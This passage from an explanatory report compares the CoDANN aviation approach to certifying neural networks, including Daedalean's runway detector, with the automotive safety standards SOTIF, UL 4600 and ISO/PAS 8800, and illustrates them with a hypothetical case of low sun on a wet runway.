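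The approval is a precedent, but the case was an easy one. The network replaces a conventional algorithm, so Collins could presumably generate as many correct answers as it needed by running the original, whereas Daedalean has to pay people to annotate photographs. Cofer, one of the three authors who describe the case as a success, works for Collins.

### A different argument for the highest level

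The FAA is also sponsoring work on the levels that the joint standard leaves out. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) builds its argument on the Overarching Properties, which the FAA and NASA are considering as the basis for an alternative means of compliance. Applicants would show that a product has three properties, whatever process they used to develop it. *Intent* means that the specified behaviour is what the users need. *Correctness* means that the product behaves as specified, and *innocuity* means that any part of it not needed for that behaviour does no unacceptable harm. The team, mostly from GE Aerospace, cites neither CoDANN report.

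Their hypothetical system steers an aircraft to the centre of the runway after touchdown. They assume it is DAL A and accept that a network will sometimes be wrong about an ordinary image. No check inside the component can detect such an error, so they use three cameras, each with its own network, and require the flight management system to announce a failure if all three disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

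This redundancy has the same weakness as CoDANN's filtering. If the networks learned from similar images, they may all make the same mistake, and then they will not disagree. Paul and colleagues call the redundancy a simple notional example. They leave open, among other questions, how to quantify a network's probability of failure and how to test whether a dataset is representative of a complex operating space. The CoDANN team was working on both in 2020. The new form of safety argument still needs statistical evidence about the network, at least when the network's input comes from a camera.

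### What manufacturers want

Bezzecchi and colleagues care more about sparing companies from having to satisfy both regulators separately than about choosing between their approaches. They fear that the cost of duplicated certification would keep machine learning out of aircraft altogether. They ask the regulators to endorse the joint standard, run joint pilot projects and accept each other's findings under the existing US–EU safety agreement. Until that happens, they advise companies to develop modular machine-learning components that can meet whichever regulator's requirement is stricter.

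They do not ask EASA to drop its objective on generalization bounds, and they read it as calling for a mix of extensive testing and theoretical analysis. That reading is looser than EASA's wording but close to what Daedalean did. EASA was already applying its concept paper to several companies' projects through special conditions, and the three authors expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025.

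Daedalean had hoped to be among the first to bring such a product to market. In 2021 it was working with Honeywell and Avidyne, and an Avidyne pilot flew the Florida tests. On its website, Daedalean describes the FAA study as "pre-work" for certifying neural networks in the United States. The FAA's agreement with Collins does not settle how a company should certify a camera system like Daedalean's.

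## Comparison with the automotive standards SOTIF and UL 4600

Carmakers face the same problem with cameras as Daedalean. A car can fail to recognise a pedestrian even when every sensor, processor and line of code works as designed. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, so it does little to address such errors. Two newer standards, neither written in response to CoDANN, do address them: ISO 21448, usually called SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), and UL 4600, which is for vehicles that operate without human supervision.

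### SOTIF: hazards without a fault

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) issued SOTIF as a provisional specification in January 2019 and as a full standard in 2022. It covers risk from functional insufficiencies and foreseeable misuse. A functional insufficiency is a weakness in a system's specification or performance, such as a camera that loses contrast in glare. It does no harm until a triggering condition, such as low sun, exposes it.

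Under SOTIF, engineers sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. According to *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022), hazard identification turns unknown hazards into known ones, and mitigation makes the known ones safe. DEEL's *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes the explicit treatment of unknown hazardous scenarios as SOTIF's original contribution. Developers may admit that they have no training data for some situations, provided that they work to reduce the number and effect of such situations.

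That work never ends, so the developer needs a rule for when to stop. An acceptance criterion sets the tolerable risk, and a validation target sets how much testing is needed to show that the system meets it. The developer counts hazardous behaviour by the car, not errors by the model. Suppose the criterion allows one injury per 10 million kilometres, and one in 100 instances of hazardous behaviour causes an injury. The developer can then tolerate one instance per 100,000 kilometres. As with any failure rate of 1 in 100,000, showing this at 95% confidence takes about 300,000 kilometres of representative driving without a failure.

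*Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) gives inputs from outside the training distribution as an example of SOTIF's unknown hazards. But the two categories only partly overlap. Engineers may know that snow is dangerous but have no training images of it. They may also have training images of a dangerous condition without noticing that their network fails on them. An out-of-distribution monitor may catch the snow, but it is much less likely to catch a condition that is already in the training data.

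### UL 4600: a safety case and its indicators

UL, an American standards body, first published UL 4600 in April 2020. The current third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), also covers trucks. Developers have to write a safety case for the whole vehicle, including any maintenance and infrastructure its safety depends on. In slides for a mining safety meeting, Fratrik and Nneji (2020) summarize the parts of such a case as three questions: "What does safe mean?" (claims), "Why do we think it's safe?" (arguments) and "Where's the data?" (evidence).

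UL 4600 gives developers long lists of prompts to help them find gaps. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* describes the prompts as graded from mandatory to recommended. UL says the lists are not exhaustive and the requirements are necessary but possibly not sufficient. At the launch, UL (2020) said the standard sets no pass mark or acceptable level of risk. It also does not prescribe a development process, so a team could use the W-shaped process to produce evidence for a UL 4600 safety case.

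According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by one of the standard's main contributors, the development team assesses the technical substance. An independent assessor then mainly audits the safety case for completeness and traceability. This assessor may work for the same company, and the developer does not have to show the safety case to anyone else.

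After release, the developer tracks safety performance indicators. Each one combines a measurement with a threshold and supports a claim in the safety case. For example, a car that relies on a majority vote among three sensors may drive safely for months while one sensor is often wrong. By counting the disagreements, the developer could discover that the claim about that sensor is false before two sensors fail together.

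### Where the three approaches differ

Published comparisons with CoDANN give little detail. Cima and colleagues describe chapter 3 of the 2020 report as a comparative survey of parallel efforts, including UL 4600 and the joint SAE–EUROCAE committee. The survey must have relied on a draft of UL 4600, because the standard came out after the project ended. This probably made little difference, since the voting draft released by UL (2019) is almost identical to the first edition. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes EASA's concept paper, AMLAS and UL 4600 in turn but does not compare them in detail. The drafters of ED-324 borrowed from UL 4600.

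The comparison in this table is therefore an inference from the three approaches, not a published finding.

| | CoDANN | SOTIF | UL 4600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the developer show? | The model meets its requirements and performs adequately on unseen data | Functional insufficiencies and foreseeable misuse create no unreasonable risk | A sound argument supports the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe |
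| How does it handle unknown conditions? | Representative data and an out-of-distribution monitor | A search for hazardous scenarios until the remaining risk is acceptable | Prompts before release and indicators afterwards |
| What do statistics contribute? | A bound on the model's expected error | A validation target for the system's behaviour | Evidence for individual claims, with no set threshold |
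| Who judges the evidence? | An aviation regulator | The developer, plus any authority that national law involves | The developer and an independent assessor, possibly an employee |
| What happens after release? | Retraining is left open; EASA later added data recording | Field monitoring and renewed analysis | Indicators show when a claim no longer holds |

The row on statistics matters most for the dispute over CoDANN, because a bound on a model's error is useful only if engineers can connect it to the behaviour of the whole system. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) make part of this connection in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*. They weight each possible input by how often it occurs in operation, which makes the model's expected error the same quantity as the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508, a general standard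 for functional safety. Engineers can then use this error in a conventional safety calculation.

Bensalem and colleagues conclude that existing methods cannot deliver provable guarantees for systems with learned components, and that standards offer only high-level principles. They call the safety of the intended functionality "the crucial gap". They propose analysing the whole system and then its learned components, and working out how statistical guarantees carry over from one level to the other. They are criticising the field rather than CoDANN, which proposed a similar plan, but the criticism applies to CoDANN wherever the step from model to system depends on an untested assumption, such as independent errors in successive frames.

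### A worked example: low sun on a wet runway

Suppose a runway detector like Daedalean's guides an aircraft that no pilot supervises. UL 4600 would not cover the system if a pilot supervised it. Wet tarmac reflects low sun into the camera, and the detector misses the runway. Only 10 of its 10,000 test images show this condition, and it failed on all 10. This case and the responses below are hypothetical, though Daedalean's system did miss runways in the evening in Florida.

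Under CoDANN, ten failures would barely change the average error, so the team would get no warning from the bound. CoDANN also requires the team to study its failure cases, and the team would probably notice the pattern if it had labelled its images by sun angle and surface. If the network had found the runway in all ten images, the team would have learned little, because ten successes are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 26% in that condition. Getting that limit below 1% takes 299 successes, and the team would have to draw about 300,000 images at random to find that many examples of the condition. The team would do better to collect these images deliberately and report the result separately.

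The average also depends on where the aircraft flies. At an airport with a west-facing runway and frequent evening rain, the condition might occur on 5% of landings, and the same network's average error would rise by 5 points. CoDANN's other defences are weak against this condition. The monitor may accept the images because the training set contained similar ones, and the tracking filter cannot fill in the runway if the network misses it for the whole approach.

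EASA's later check on pairs of conditions would help if the team had listed both sun elevation and surface wetness as parameters. But the glare also depends on a third parameter, the direction of the approach, so good results with the sun behind the aircraft could hide bad ones with the sun ahead.

SOTIF engineers would begin by asking what could blind the camera. Glare is a familiar weakness, so they might predict the problem without any images, then add another kind of sensor or forbid approaches in glare. They could still miss the problem if they analysed low sun and wet surfaces separately, and test landings would be an unreliable way to catch it. If the condition occurs once in 1,000 landings, a programme of 1,000 landings has a 37% chance of never encountering it, and about 3,000 are needed for a 95% chance of encountering it at least once.

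Under UL 4600, the developer would have to support a claim that the detector works throughout its ODD. A good assessor would look for evidence about glare, but a careless one might accept the low average error, since the standard sets no minimum and the evidence would be traceable to the claim. In service, the developer could count approaches on which GPS and a runway database indicated that the runway was in view but the detector found nothing. This would expose the problem only after aircraft had encountered it, and a threshold based on a fleet-wide average might hide it again.

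SOTIF's search for triggering conditions therefore seems the most useful addition to CoDANN, because it gives the team a reason to look for a rare failure before one appears in the data. The team would still need CoDANN's measurements to show that its fix worked.

### Causes and correlations

Safety engineers normally want to know why a failure happens. Condurache, in *A Safety View on Generalization for Machine Learning*, points out that machine learning makes this hard, because a model relies on correlations in its data rather than an understanding of what produced them. Condurache works at Bosch, a major supplier to carmakers, and his objection applies to machine learning in general. In the example, the network may have learned that a runway is a dark strip with bright markings, and a wet runway in low sun doesn't look like that. Nobody could confirm that explanation by reading the network's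 parameters.

He lists nine safety concerns about such systems but does not conclude that they cannot be safe. He traces eight of the concerns to the data, the design or the development environment, where engineers can address them. The ninth is incomprehensible behaviour, about which he thinks "we can do little". Low sun on wet tarmac fits his concern about a "missing (long) tail" of rare events that the sample barely covers. His remedy is continuous sampling, in which developers keep looking for inputs that the model handles badly, add them to the data and retrain. That suits a car company with a large fleet better than an aircraft manufacturer, which would presumably need approval for each retrained model.

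CoDANN's failure analysis addresses part of the objection. Its fault trees trace the causal steps from a missed runway to a loss of guidance, and Daedalean's staff could attribute several of the Florida failures to a slow detector or a wrong database entry. For errors inside the network, the analysis identifies conditions that accompany a failure but not which of them cause it. If all ten low-sun images came from one airport, unusual runway markings there might be the cause rather than the sun.

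The team could settle that with a controlled experiment, flying the same approach on wet and dry evenings and then with the sun behind the aircraft. If the failures occurred only with the reflection, the team would have found a triggering condition in SOTIF's sense, even if it couldn't explain the failures in terms of the network's parameters. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) likewise looks for causes outside the network, such as unsuitable training data or an unforeseen change in the environment. Knowing such a cause is enough to design a remedy but not to rule out other triggers, so Condurache's objection still has force where a single unexplained failure could be catastrophic.

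### ISO/PAS 8800 brings cars closer to CoDANN

ISO has since published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles that supplements ISO 26262 and SOTIF. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) dates it to 2024 and describes its safety lifecycle as an extension of the automotive V-model. CoDANN had extended aviation's V-model in much the same way, so ISO/PAS 8800 is a closer counterpart to learning assurance than SOTIF or UL 4600.

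*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists several sources from which developers derive requirements for the AI system, including a definition of the input space, safety analyses and insufficiencies discovered in operation. For example, if a network in service missed a runway in low sun, developers could add a new requirement for it. CoDANN did not develop a process for turning problems found in service into requirements.

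*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that somebody has already converted the acceptable risk for the vehicle into an error rate for the AI component. It argues that nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over. Aviation has an established limit on catastrophic failures per flight hour, but Daedalean's engineers still had to convert it into an error rate per image, which is difficult because frames are correlated.

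The automotive standards also complement one another. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) describes ISO 26262 and SOTIF as insufficient for the higher levels of automation, and adds UL 4600 and ISO 5083 to fill the gap. CoDANN covers only part of what this combination does, so comparing it with any one of these standards is a little unfair to both.

### How far the comparison holds

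A car in difficulty can often slow down and stop, whereas an aircraft that abandons an approach still has to land somewhere, perhaps in the same lighting conditions. Cars also meet far more pedestrians, cyclists and other unexpected hazards, and a large fleet can collect rare cases much faster than a few test aircraft can.

Aviation and automotive failure targets are not comparable. Airliner developers have a limit to meet, whereas developers using SOTIF must justify their own acceptance criterion and UL 4600 gives no figure. A safety argument good enough for a car may be several orders of magnitude too weak for an airliner.

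Approval also differs, even within Europe. Contissa, Galli and colleagues (2024) review the national rules for testing automated vehicles on public roads in *Innovative approaches to approval and certification*. Denmark relies on an independent assessor, the Czech Republic and Estonia on a public authority, and Hungary on the applicant's own assessment. An aircraft manufacturer can adopt SOTIF's search for triggering conditions or UL 4600's indicators without permission, but EASA or the FAA would still decide whether the resulting evidence was enough.
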